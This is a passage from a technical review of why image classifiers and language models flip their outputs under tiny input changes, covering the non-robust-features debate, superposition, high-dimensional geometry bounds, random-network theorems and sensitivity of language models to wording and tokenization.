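Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, proposed that the attack might add faint traces of robust features to the images. He found that when the target labels were random, these traces could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agreed that this could happen and gave the example of a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by 0.1. If the target labels are random, the feature's correlation with the label starts at zero and the attack raises it to about 0.1, which is enough to learn from. But if a fixed rule swaps the two labels, the correlation starts at −1 and rises only to −0.9. A model that used the feature would still give the wrong answer, so leakage cannot explain the results in the last row of the table.

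Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the perturbations are not essential by training a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled. This model also generalised to the original test set. He therefore described the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this result supports their account. If a model labels a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, a second model trained on that error will learn the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. The reply is reasonable, but it also means that models can learn from apparently wrong labels without adversarial examples.

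Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that carry no feature a new network can use. He attacked one ResNet18, a common image-recognition network, while keeping ten separately trained copies on the right answer. Each step of the attack reduced

L(f, x, t) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, fᵢ are the ten copies and y is the true class. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 with a rule that moved every label on by one class. The table gives his results for an ℓ∞ budget of eight shades.

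| Measure | Standard PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Transfer to a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling experiment: agreement with true labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Relabelling experiment: agreement with moved labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations exploit quirks of a single network, which is what people usually mean by a bug. A new network trained on images with these perturbations learned from the visible content and reproduced the wrong labels on 75.9% of test images. Even with standard PGD, the new network followed the visible content more often than the perturbations. In a similar test with an ℓ2 budget, the network followed the perturbations more often, matching the true labels on 33.2% of test images and the wrong labels on 27.3%. Engstrom and colleagues also report that networks in their own fixed-rule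 experiment relied more on the perturbations. How much a network learns from the perturbations thus depends on the attack and its budget.

Nakkiran also built a dataset with no fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear classifier withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet18 trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01. The weakness came from memorising the wrong labels, since the network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the data.

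Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing bugs will therefore not remove the problem. Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. Nakkiran argued that every dataset has non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them, because for any robust feature one can write down a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data. In reply to a related point from Goh, Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their formal framework allows features they did not have in mind. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the account than the formulas are.

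In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected to the word "useful". They followed the method of Ilyas and colleagues to build training sets that contained only robust or only non-robust features. They trained networks on these sets using ordinary supervised learning and three methods that need no labels: matching altered views of the same image, filling in masked patches, and removing added noise with a diffusion model. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from natural images.

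On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced collection of small photographs, non-robust features kept 64.5% of the natural accuracy under supervised learning but only 14.1% with the diffusion model, while robust features kept 88.0% and 86.1%. Li and colleagues call non-robust features "paradigm-wise shortcuts", patterns that help with only one way of learning. This undermines the idea that such features capture something important about the objects in the pictures. It weakens the explanation of why small changes flip a supervised classifier's output less, because a shortcut that works for supervised learning is enough to make that classifier vulnerable.

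Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, to test networks trained on the "robust" images. Networks trained with supervised learning showed limited robustness, and those trained with the other methods showed hardly any. Removing non-robust features from the data may therefore protect a network less than the original experiment suggested.

### More features than dimensions

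The second account concerns how a network stores what it has learned. "Feature" here means a concept that the network represents, such as "has wheels" or "is a cat", by a direction in the space of its internal activations. If feature i is active to the degree aᵢ and has the direction vᵢ, the activation vector is

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ.

A space with m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, so a network with more features than dimensions has to let some of the features' directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition if the network can still approximately recover the features. It is common in large models. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, and that the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens (the pieces of text it can output) from 4,096 dimensions.

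To read feature j, the network measures how far h extends in the direction vⱼ. For directions of length 1, this gives

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ),

where the sum runs over all the other features i. The first term is the feature's own value. The second is interference, in which every other active feature contributes in proportion to its overlap with feature j. On ordinary inputs most features are inactive, so the interference stays small. An attacker can activate features in combinations that never occur in ordinary data.

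Consider a network with three classes and two internal dimensions. The input has one component per class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest component. Let the directions be v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The third direction has an overlap of 0.71 with each of the others, so the class scores are

- z₁ = a₁ + 0.71a₃
- z₂ = a₂ + 0.71a₃
- z₃ = a₃ + 0.71a₁ + 0.71a₂.

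For the input (1, 0, 0), the scores are 1, 0 and 0.71, and the network correctly chooses class 1. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation that makes classes 1 and 3 tie is (−0.13, 0.31, 0.13), with a length of 0.36. It changes the input to (0.87, 0.31, 0.13), where classes 1 and 3 both score 0.96. A slightly longer perturbation changes the answer to class 3, although the component for class 1 is still by far the largest. Most of the change is in the component for class 2, which is neither the original answer nor the new one. Increasing this component raises z₃ through the overlap without changing z₁.

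With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the shortest perturbation to a tie would have length 0.71 and produce the input (0.5, 0, 0.5), where the correct answer is also a tie. Any further change would alter both the correct answer and the network's answer.

Overlap does not always create this weakness, because the risk depends on how the directions are arranged as well as on how many there are. If the three directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane, each overlap is −0.5, and each score equals 1.5aⱼ − 0.5(a₁ + a₂ + a₃). The second term is the same for all three classes, so the class with the largest component always has the highest score. This network also stores three features in two dimensions, but no perturbation can make it output the wrong class.

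### Tests in small networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed the link between superposition and adversarial examples. In the small networks it studied, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. The paper also acknowledges compelling theories that explain adversarial examples without superposition.

Stevinson and colleagues tested the link on a larger version of the three-class problem. Each class had its own block of input components, and the correct answer was the class whose block had the largest sum. The network compressed the input into a bottleneck with fewer dimensions than classes, then computed the class scores from it. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could recompute the correct answer after every attack and count only genuine errors.

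In these networks, the best perturbation for moving an input from one class to another changes each component in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two class directions. PGD's perturbations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with this optimum, and they were just as close when Stevinson and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the class scores.

The networks were also less robust when they had more classes per dimension. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% at one class per dimension to 75.8% at two, 31.0% at three and 11.1% at four. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks produced a genuine error. In another test, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to keep a direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks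 between the remaining classes then left that class's input components unchanged.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) studied networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Such networks store more features when each one is active less often, so they could vary superposition by changing how often features appeared in the data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs with opposite directions. When they instead made the networks more robust through adversarial training, the number of features per dimension fell. Features in ordinary networks overlapped about twice as much on average as those in robust networks.

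Together, the two experiments suggest that superposition and robustness affect each other, at least in small networks. The first experiment is harder to interpret because varying how often features appear also changes the inputs used to test robustness. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the link look weaker than it is, and the adversarially trained networks showed the same trend when compared on the same data. Some robust networks withstood attacks better than their level of superposition predicted, which fits the earlier point about how features are arranged.

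### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues next added a bottleneck to vision transformers, image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of patches. For each attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the class scores would change, and compared the prediction with the measured changes. They left out the original and target classes because any successful attack has to change those two scores. In one example, an attack that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as predicted.

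For CIFAR-10, the correlation between the profiles was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck and 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one. Networks without an added bottleneck showed a similar pattern when weight decay, a training technique that keeps weights small, compressed their representations. As the effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The shape of these attacks therefore reflects interference when the network has few dimensions.

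Widening the bottleneck made the networks only slightly harder to attack. Under attack with a budget of two shades, the narrowest networks had an accuracy of 11.5% and the widest 13.8%, compared with 57.6% and 89.1% on unaltered images. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose much more with width, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability is not simply a loss of capacity. But widening the bottleneck also removed most of the interference between class directions, so the remaining vulnerability might come from interference in earlier layers or from an unrelated weakness.

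Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a full-sized network, so they looked for signs of it in ResNet18. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned directions. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples activated an average of 351 learned directions in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for unaltered images. An attack that works through many interfering features should have this effect, but a strong attack might also have it for other reasons.

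In their review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) question how strongly these results support overlap as a cause of the vulnerability. The formula for the best perturbation holds for any linear bottleneck and readout, so agreement with PGD does not by itself show that overlap is the cause. The test with perpendicular directions is better evidence, but it changes both the overlap and the number of dimensions relative to the number of classes. In the vision transformers, Stevinson and colleagues measured a correlation with class directions in the final layer and did not recover the features of earlier layers. Shi and colleagues also note that nobody has ruled out other reasons why a sparse autoencoder might fit a robust network more closely.

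A different measurement gives a conflicting result. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates a network's effective number of features from how evenly activity spreads over the directions that a sparse autoencoder has learned. Adversarial training reduced this number when the task was hard relative to the network's capacity, but could increase it on simple tasks with capacity to spare. If superposition caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce the number. Both this estimate and the reconstruction error are indirect, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the importance of superposition in ordinary deep networks remains unresolved.

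### Why attacks transfer

Under the first account, adversarial examples transfer because models trained on similar data learn the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on the fixed-rule images they had made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred more often to the designs that learned more from these images. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that Nakkiran's perturbations fit the same trend, since they neither transferred nor taught a new network anything useful.

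In the superposition account, transfer depends on how each model arranges its features. Rotating all the feature directions together leaves every overlap unchanged, so two models that differ only by a rotation have the same best perturbations. If the arrangements differ in other ways, contributions that add up in one model can cancel in the other. Networks tend to reduce the overlap between features that often occur together, so Stevinson and colleagues changed the training data to produce the rise in transfer mentioned earlier. The transfer rate was 5% when features occurred independently, and separately trained networks settled on different arrangements. The rate was 33% when features occurred in pairs. It reached 98% when the data linked all the features in a ring, so that neighbours tended to occur together, and the networks learned nearly the same arrangement.

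Both accounts therefore trace transfer to the training data and can explain why a perturbation that looks like noise affects two models in the same way. They differ on whether learning the same predictive patterns is enough for attacks to transfer. In the experiment with independent features, all the networks learned the same task from the same kinds of evidence, with over 95% accuracy, but attacks rarely transferred. Transfer therefore depended on how the networks arranged their features as well as on what they had learned to recognise. But an arrangement belongs to one trained network, so it does not directly explain the relabelling result, in which a new network learns from perturbations made for another. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features, but they did not test this.

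### Sufficient and necessary causes

Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. Their small networks support the first part, in the sense that overlapping directions can produce adversarial examples even when every input component is real evidence for its class. The arrangement at 120 degrees shows that not every overlap is harmful. A network can also be vulnerable without superposition. The feature that averaged 3,072 faint signals can serve as a complete classifier with a single score. It stores no overlapping features, yet a change of just over half the five shades mentioned earlier flips its typical answer.

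Non-robust features are not necessary either. Nakkiran's network became vulnerable by memorising wrong labels, even though its black and white images had no fragile pattern. Several of these causes may be present in the same network. Stevinson and colleagues expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation, so a defence that removes one cause may leave another that makes the model's output nearly as easy to change.

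## Why inputs with many dimensions make flips easier

Another explanation relies on the shape of the input space rather than on the features a model learns from its training data. When inputs have thousands of dimensions, so little of the space is far from a decision boundary that almost any input may lie near one, whatever the model has learned.

### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone paints half of a sphere of radius 1 red. If the red area spreads by 0.1 along the surface, it covers 55% of the sphere. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same spread would leave less than a seven-millionth of the surface unpainted. This happens because a point on such a sphere has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 0.018 in size. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies close to the equator, whichever direction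 counts as up.

This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any region of substantial volume.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 occupy a cube instead of a sphere, but the effect is similar. Suppose a classifier answers A if the average of an input's n components is above 0.5 and B otherwise, and the inputs are uniform random noise. The shortest path to the decision boundary changes every component by the same amount. The sum of the components has a standard deviation of √(n/12), and dividing the sum's deviation from n/2 by √n gives the distance to the boundary, so that distance has a typical size of √(1/12), or 0.29, for any n. More than 99.9% of inputs lie within a distance of 1 of the boundary, while two random inputs are typically √(n/6) apart, which is 22.6 for 3,072 components.

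### A bound for any classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved that no other boundary can do much better. Their classifier gives every point of the cube a label. They consider a class c whose region fills at most half the cube, a condition that at most one class can fail. Let U be the highest density of the inputs in class c, on a scale where a uniform spread over the cube has density 1. A random input from class c is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with a probability of at least

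1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The theorem as printed has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified as a typo. The form above follows from the proof.

The proof starts from the region that the classifier does not label c. This region covers at least half the cube, so all but a share of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube lies within ε of it. An input from class c is safe only if it falls in the remainder. The density of class c is at most U there, so such an input is safe with probability at most U · e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

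For a class spread uniformly over the cube, U is 1. With ε = 1, the share of safe inputs is at most 0.043/6.28, or 0.7%, so at least 99.3% of inputs are misclassified or have an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The number of components does not appear in the bound, but the change to each component shrinks as the number grows. A perturbation of length 1 spread evenly over 3,072 components changes each one by 1/√3072, or 0.018, which is about 4.6 shades. Spread over the 150,528 components of a 224 by 224 colour image, it changes each one by only two-thirds of a shade.

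The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. A classifier that checks only whether one component is above 0.5 also splits the cube in half, and an attacker with a budget of eight shades can flip it on only 6% of uniform inputs. The same attacker can flip the classifier that uses the average on practically every input, because the change moves the average by about six standard deviations. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions come close to their ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof would not improve the bound much.

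Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the argument to targeted attacks. If every class fills at least a share V of the cube, an attacker needs an extra distance of about √(ln(1/V)/π) to reach a chosen class rather than just any other class. With ten classes of equal volume, the extra distance is 0.86. For uniform inputs, at least 95.7% of points lie within about 1.86 of whichever class the attacker chooses. The extra distance does not depend on n, so the extra change per pixel also shrinks as images get larger.

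### Real images occupy very little of the cube

Unlike uniform noise, photographs tend to have similar values in neighbouring pixels, and the images in a class take up a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. Suppose a class lies within a box half as wide as the cube in each of 3,072 directions. The box's volume is 1/2³⁰⁷², so U is at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound then stays below zero, and so doesn't guarantee that any inputs are vulnerable, until ε reaches about 26. That is more than the typical distance between two random points in the whole cube.

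Shafahi and colleagues studied this problem by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. They proved that the ℓ2 distance at which every classifier becomes vulnerable also grows by a factor of b, so the change to each pixel stays the same. U grows just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra dimensions. Adversarially trained classifiers behaved consistently with this result, but ordinary classifiers became much easier to fool on the larger digits, which Shafahi and colleagues attribute to weak training.

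Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The two have almost the same number of components, 3,136 and 3,072, but the photographs were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They concluded that the complexity of the images matters more than the number of dimensions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated from samples how strongly real data concentrate, and also found that concentration of measure could not be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

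### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the question round and asked what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. A class is localised, in the term that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use, if all but a share δ of its inputs lie in a set S with

volume(S) ≤ C · e^(−nε),

where C is a constant. Pal and colleagues proved that if a classifier makes errors on at most a share δ of inputs under every ℓ2 perturbation up to ε, at least one class must be localised.

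The proof uses the fact that most of a high-dimensional region's volume lies near its surface. Removing the outer 1% of the radius from a ball in 3,072 dimensions leaves only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume. A safe input must lie at least ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. For most of a class to be safe, most of its inputs must therefore fit into a similarly tiny core.

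Localisation alone is not enough, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore also require separation between classes. Each class must have its own set, and at most a share γ of its inputs may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then assign to each class the points within ε of its set, with some adjustment where these regions overlap, leaving at most a share δ + γ of inputs vulnerable.

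One of their examples places class 1 within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point on a high-dimensional sphere and spreads class 2 evenly over the rest. The density of class 1 rises so steeply towards the fixed point that its members are equally likely to lie at any distance from 0 to 0.1. An attacker who can move an input by at most 0.01 can flip only the tenth of class 1 nearest the border and almost none of class 2. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues still holds here but guarantees nothing, because the density of class 1 has no upper limit.

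Pal and colleagues take human vision as evidence that a robust classifier is possible for natural images. But their result shows only that such a classifier exists when the conditions hold. It doesn't provide a general way to find that classifier, and ordinary training may produce a different one that is equally accurate on unaltered inputs.

### Changing the resolution while keeping the content

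Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the effect of image size in practice by shrinking large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side. The images were photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed), photographs of food (Food-30) and pictures from ten image generators (ResynthDB), where the task was to identify the generator. For each dataset and resolution, they trained four types of network, once in the ordinary way and once with each of three defences (adversarial training, JPEG compression and noise removal), for a total of 192 networks.

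They then used a form of PGD to look for the smallest change that would flip each correctly classified image. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per component that was enough to flip 90% of these images. The table gives the results for the most robust network at each resolution, with the square root of each figure converted to shades.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 pixels | 400 × 400 pixels | Reduction in mean squared change |
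|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ (6.6 shades) | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ (1.7 shades) | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ (4.5 shades) | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ (1.9 shades) | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ (2.2 shades) | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ (0.4 shades) | 23 times |

Flips became easier in that each pixel had to change less. The total ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose, from about 2.9 to 4.6 for VegSeed, because the larger images have 39 times as many components. The mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the ℓ2 distance had stayed constant, as it does in the bound for uniform data. If the extra pixels had only copied their neighbours, as in the enlarged digits, the mean squared change needed to flip the best possible classifier would not have fallen. The measured reductions lie between these two cases.

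Targeted attacks followed the same trend. As noted earlier, the difference in mean squared change between targeted and untargeted attacks narrowed, but the ratio between them was less regular. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, while on ResynthDB it was 3.5 at the lowest resolution and 3.9 at the highest.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested whether their image classes filled enough of the cube for the theory to apply. They enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images varied most, and computed

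λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

A larger λ means a smaller box, and e^(−λ) is its average width (the geometric mean of its sides). For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the average width fell from 0.45 to 0.05. A box fitted to fewer images than dimensions has no volume, so the researchers had to create about 100 altered versions of each VegSeed image, using rotations, crops and similar changes. These estimates are rough because the boxes partly reflect the alterations.

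Even so, with λ = 0.80, the bound becomes informative only when the mean squared change reaches about 0.25, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by half the range from black to white. The attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

The predicted trend can hold even though the assumption behind it fails, because the theorem implies that nearby adversarial examples must exist if a class is spread out but does not rule them out if the class is tightly localised. The conditions of Pal and colleagues do not settle whether a trained network will be robust either. Nobody has a practical way to check the separation between classes of natural images, and the network is not necessarily the robust classifier that their result allows.

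Other mechanisms could produce the same trend. When a network responds roughly linearly, an attacker who can change more input components can add up more small effects. Larger versions of a photograph also contain fine detail that shrinking removes, so the network may have more faint patterns to rely on even when the visible content is the same. The large effect on ResynthDB fits this explanation, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest the effect may be stronger when a task depends on weaker cues. They leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks.

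### How much of the input space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at the regions that a network assigns to its classes instead of the regions that real images occupy. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample it, they ran a gradient search like PGD, but started from an image of uniform random noise, set no budget, and raised the class's probability until it passed 0.9. They repeated this up to a million times per class and measured how many directions the resulting images spread into. Their main measure was the participation ratio,

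d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²),

where each λ is now the variance of the samples along one of n perpendicular directions. If all the variance lies along one direction, d is 1. If the samples vary equally in every direction, d is n.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for natural images. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a string of meaningless letters produced a region of about the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

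In an ordinary network the gradient search barely moves the image, so the samples behind the figure of 3,060 remain close to the noise they started from. A million samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The measurement therefore shows that noise from all over the cube lies a short distance from inputs that the network confidently assigns to any chosen class, but it does not measure the volume of the class's region.

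Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model to explain why a higher dimension should bring a region closer to every input. They replaced the region with a filled ellipsoid of dimension d at a random position in a space of dimension D. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. Every direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance, since the point and the ellipsoid cannot be brought together along it. The second term covers any remaining gap along the ellipsoid's own directions. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term alone is 509. In the simulations of Salvatore and colleagues, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

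The model explains the direction of the effect better than its size. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, but the usual CIFAR-10 limit of eight shades per component allows a length of at most 1.7. A real network's region is also much more complicated than an ellipsoid, and it could pass close to every image without having a large volume.

### The test on 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues then predicted that more robust networks would have lower-dimensional class regions and that random points would lie further from those regions. Both predictions held when they tested them on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by robust accuracy. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, still far above the 10 for natural images. The average squared distance from random noise to a sample rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional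 regions to about 600 for the lowest. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly smaller.

For most networks the samples looked like noise, but one network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. These came from its lowest-dimensional regions, with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

A highly robust network with class regions as large as an ordinary network's would have shown that low dimension is not necessary for robustness. None of the 18 networks was such a case, although one reached 43% robust accuracy with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. But the correlation across networks does not establish that lowering the dimension makes a network robust. Adversarial training penalises a network for changing its answer near the training images, so it could both shrink the class regions and raise robust accuracy, even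 if the dimension itself had no effect on robustness.

The measurements also depend on each other. Samples that hardly move from uniform noise have a high participation ratio almost automatically, so some of the link between distance and dimension comes from the sampling method. The 0.9 threshold may matter too, because robust networks typically give only 60% to 70% confidence to test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give more than 95%. The threshold therefore selects unusually confident inputs for robust networks but fairly typical ones for ordinary networks. A stronger test would reduce the dimension by some means other than adversarial training and then measure robust accuracy.

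### Networks with random weights

The results on random networks make assumptions about the weights instead of the data. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel proved one such result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. They showed that for a fixed input with components between −1 and 1 and a network with random weights, a single gradient step of bounded ℓ2 length flips the network's answer with a probability of at least 95%.

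The bound on the step does not grow with the number of input dimensions, n. If most components are well away from zero, the input's length grows in proportion to √n, so the necessary step becomes a smaller fraction of that length as n increases. Daniely and Mehalel note that this distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of about the input's length divided by √n.

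The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The network's score is at most some constant a in absolute value, the length of its gradient is at least some constant C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The slope therefore stays at 2C/3 or more along a path that follows the gradient. Over a distance of 2a/C, the score changes by at least 4a/3, which is enough to take it past zero. The full proof gets the same result with a single step instead of a continuous path.

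The theorem has several conditions:

- The network has two possible answers, given by the sign of its score.
- The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution, as in a common way of setting them before training.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows, and the layers do not widen too much from one to the next.
- The activation function, the nonlinear step after each layer, is smooth. This excludes the widely used ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result for it.

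The theorem also gives no figure for a particular network, because the permitted length of the step depends on constants it does not specify. The earlier *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) requires randomness only in the first layer and allows any width or depth after it. But the distances it gives are larger than necessary, and it gives no way to find the adversarial examples.

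Some limit on depth is unavoidable if every layer is random. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that, with a probability of at least 90%, a sufficiently deep random network with suitable layer widths gives nearly the same score to every input on a sphere. Such a network's answer never flips, but the network is useless as a classifier. The proof requires at least d³ layers for an input of dimension d, or about 29 billion layers for 3,072 components, so this exception doesn't apply to networks of practical depth.

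A random network has learned nothing, so these theorems show that a network can be easy to flip without having learned any fragile pattern from data. They do not settle whether trained networks are also easy to flip, because they assume independent weights, and training adjusts the weights together to fit particular data. Training can also increase the margin or flatten the gradient around the inputs that matter. The theorems cover most random networks but not all, and trained networks may be among the exceptions. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, withstood PGD on nearly half of its test images.

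## Language models and small changes of wording, format or image

The attacks on image classifiers change pixel values by tiny amounts, but text can't be changed this way. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks in the model's fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with a learned list of numbers, called a vector. An attacker can still use a gradient to find which direction to move the vector, but a small step in that direction usually ends at a point that doesn't match any token. The attacker has to replace the whole token, which swaps its vector for that of another token.

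Vassilev and colleagues list evasion only among attacks on predictive systems such as classifiers, and use other categories for generative models. But a language model that answers "yes" to a question and "no" to a trivially edited copy has changed its answer in the same sense as the panda classifier. People also alter prompts and images to get around a model's safety refusals, which is a different aim from changing its answer to an ordinary question.

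### When two texts are nearly identical

Text needs a substitute for the budget ε. Two texts can count as nearly identical if they have the same meaning, look the same on a screen, or have a small edit distance, which is the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one into the other. Texts that are close by one of these measures are often far apart by another.

| Change | Same meaning | Edit distance | Same appearance | Should the answer stay the same? |
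|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is safe" → "The drug is not safe" | no | 4 | no | no |
| "now approved" → "not approved" | no | 1 | almost | no |
| "radiator" → "radiatr" | yes | 1 | almost | yes |
| Latin "a" → Cyrillic "а" | yes | 1 | yes | yes |
| "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?" → "What kind of energy comes from a radiator?" | yes | large | no | yes |

Edit distance fails to capture the change when "not" is added to a sentence, because just four characters, including the space, reverse the meaning. A model that keeps its answer after this change is wrong under the error-region definition, even though its prediction is the same. Even a one-character typo can be harmless or decisive. A Cyrillic letter can look the same as a Latin one to a reader but has a different character code, so the tokenizer usually splits the word into different, rarer pieces.

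The same characters can reach a model as different tokens. In a multiple-choice prompt, the tokenizer can attach the space before the answer letter to that letter or keep it separate. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that attaching it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 61.5% to 63.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects. Relabelling or reordering the options had a smaller effect.

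Comparing meaning is the only test that gives the right verdict in every row of the table, but no formula computes meaning exactly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) approximated it with several filters. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases and discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model checked that each version followed from the other. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the questions matched 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. A few of the flips in such a study may therefore reflect a real change in meaning, though stricter checks did not alter the conclusions.

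### From one token to the opposite answer

In most language models, each layer updates the vector at every position by mixing in information from earlier positions, a step called attention. Changing a token can therefore alter the vectors at every later position but not at earlier ones. The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software running the model picks the most probable token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

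Suppose someone asks, "Is a tomato a vegetable?", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 and "no" a probability of 0.48. Adding a space before the question mark changes the tokens, and the two probabilities swap. Greedy decoding always outputs the most probable token, however small its lead, so it answers "yes" to the original and "no" to the copy. Sampling from these probabilities would instead produce "yes" in 52% of runs on the original and 48% on the copy, a difference that few users would notice.

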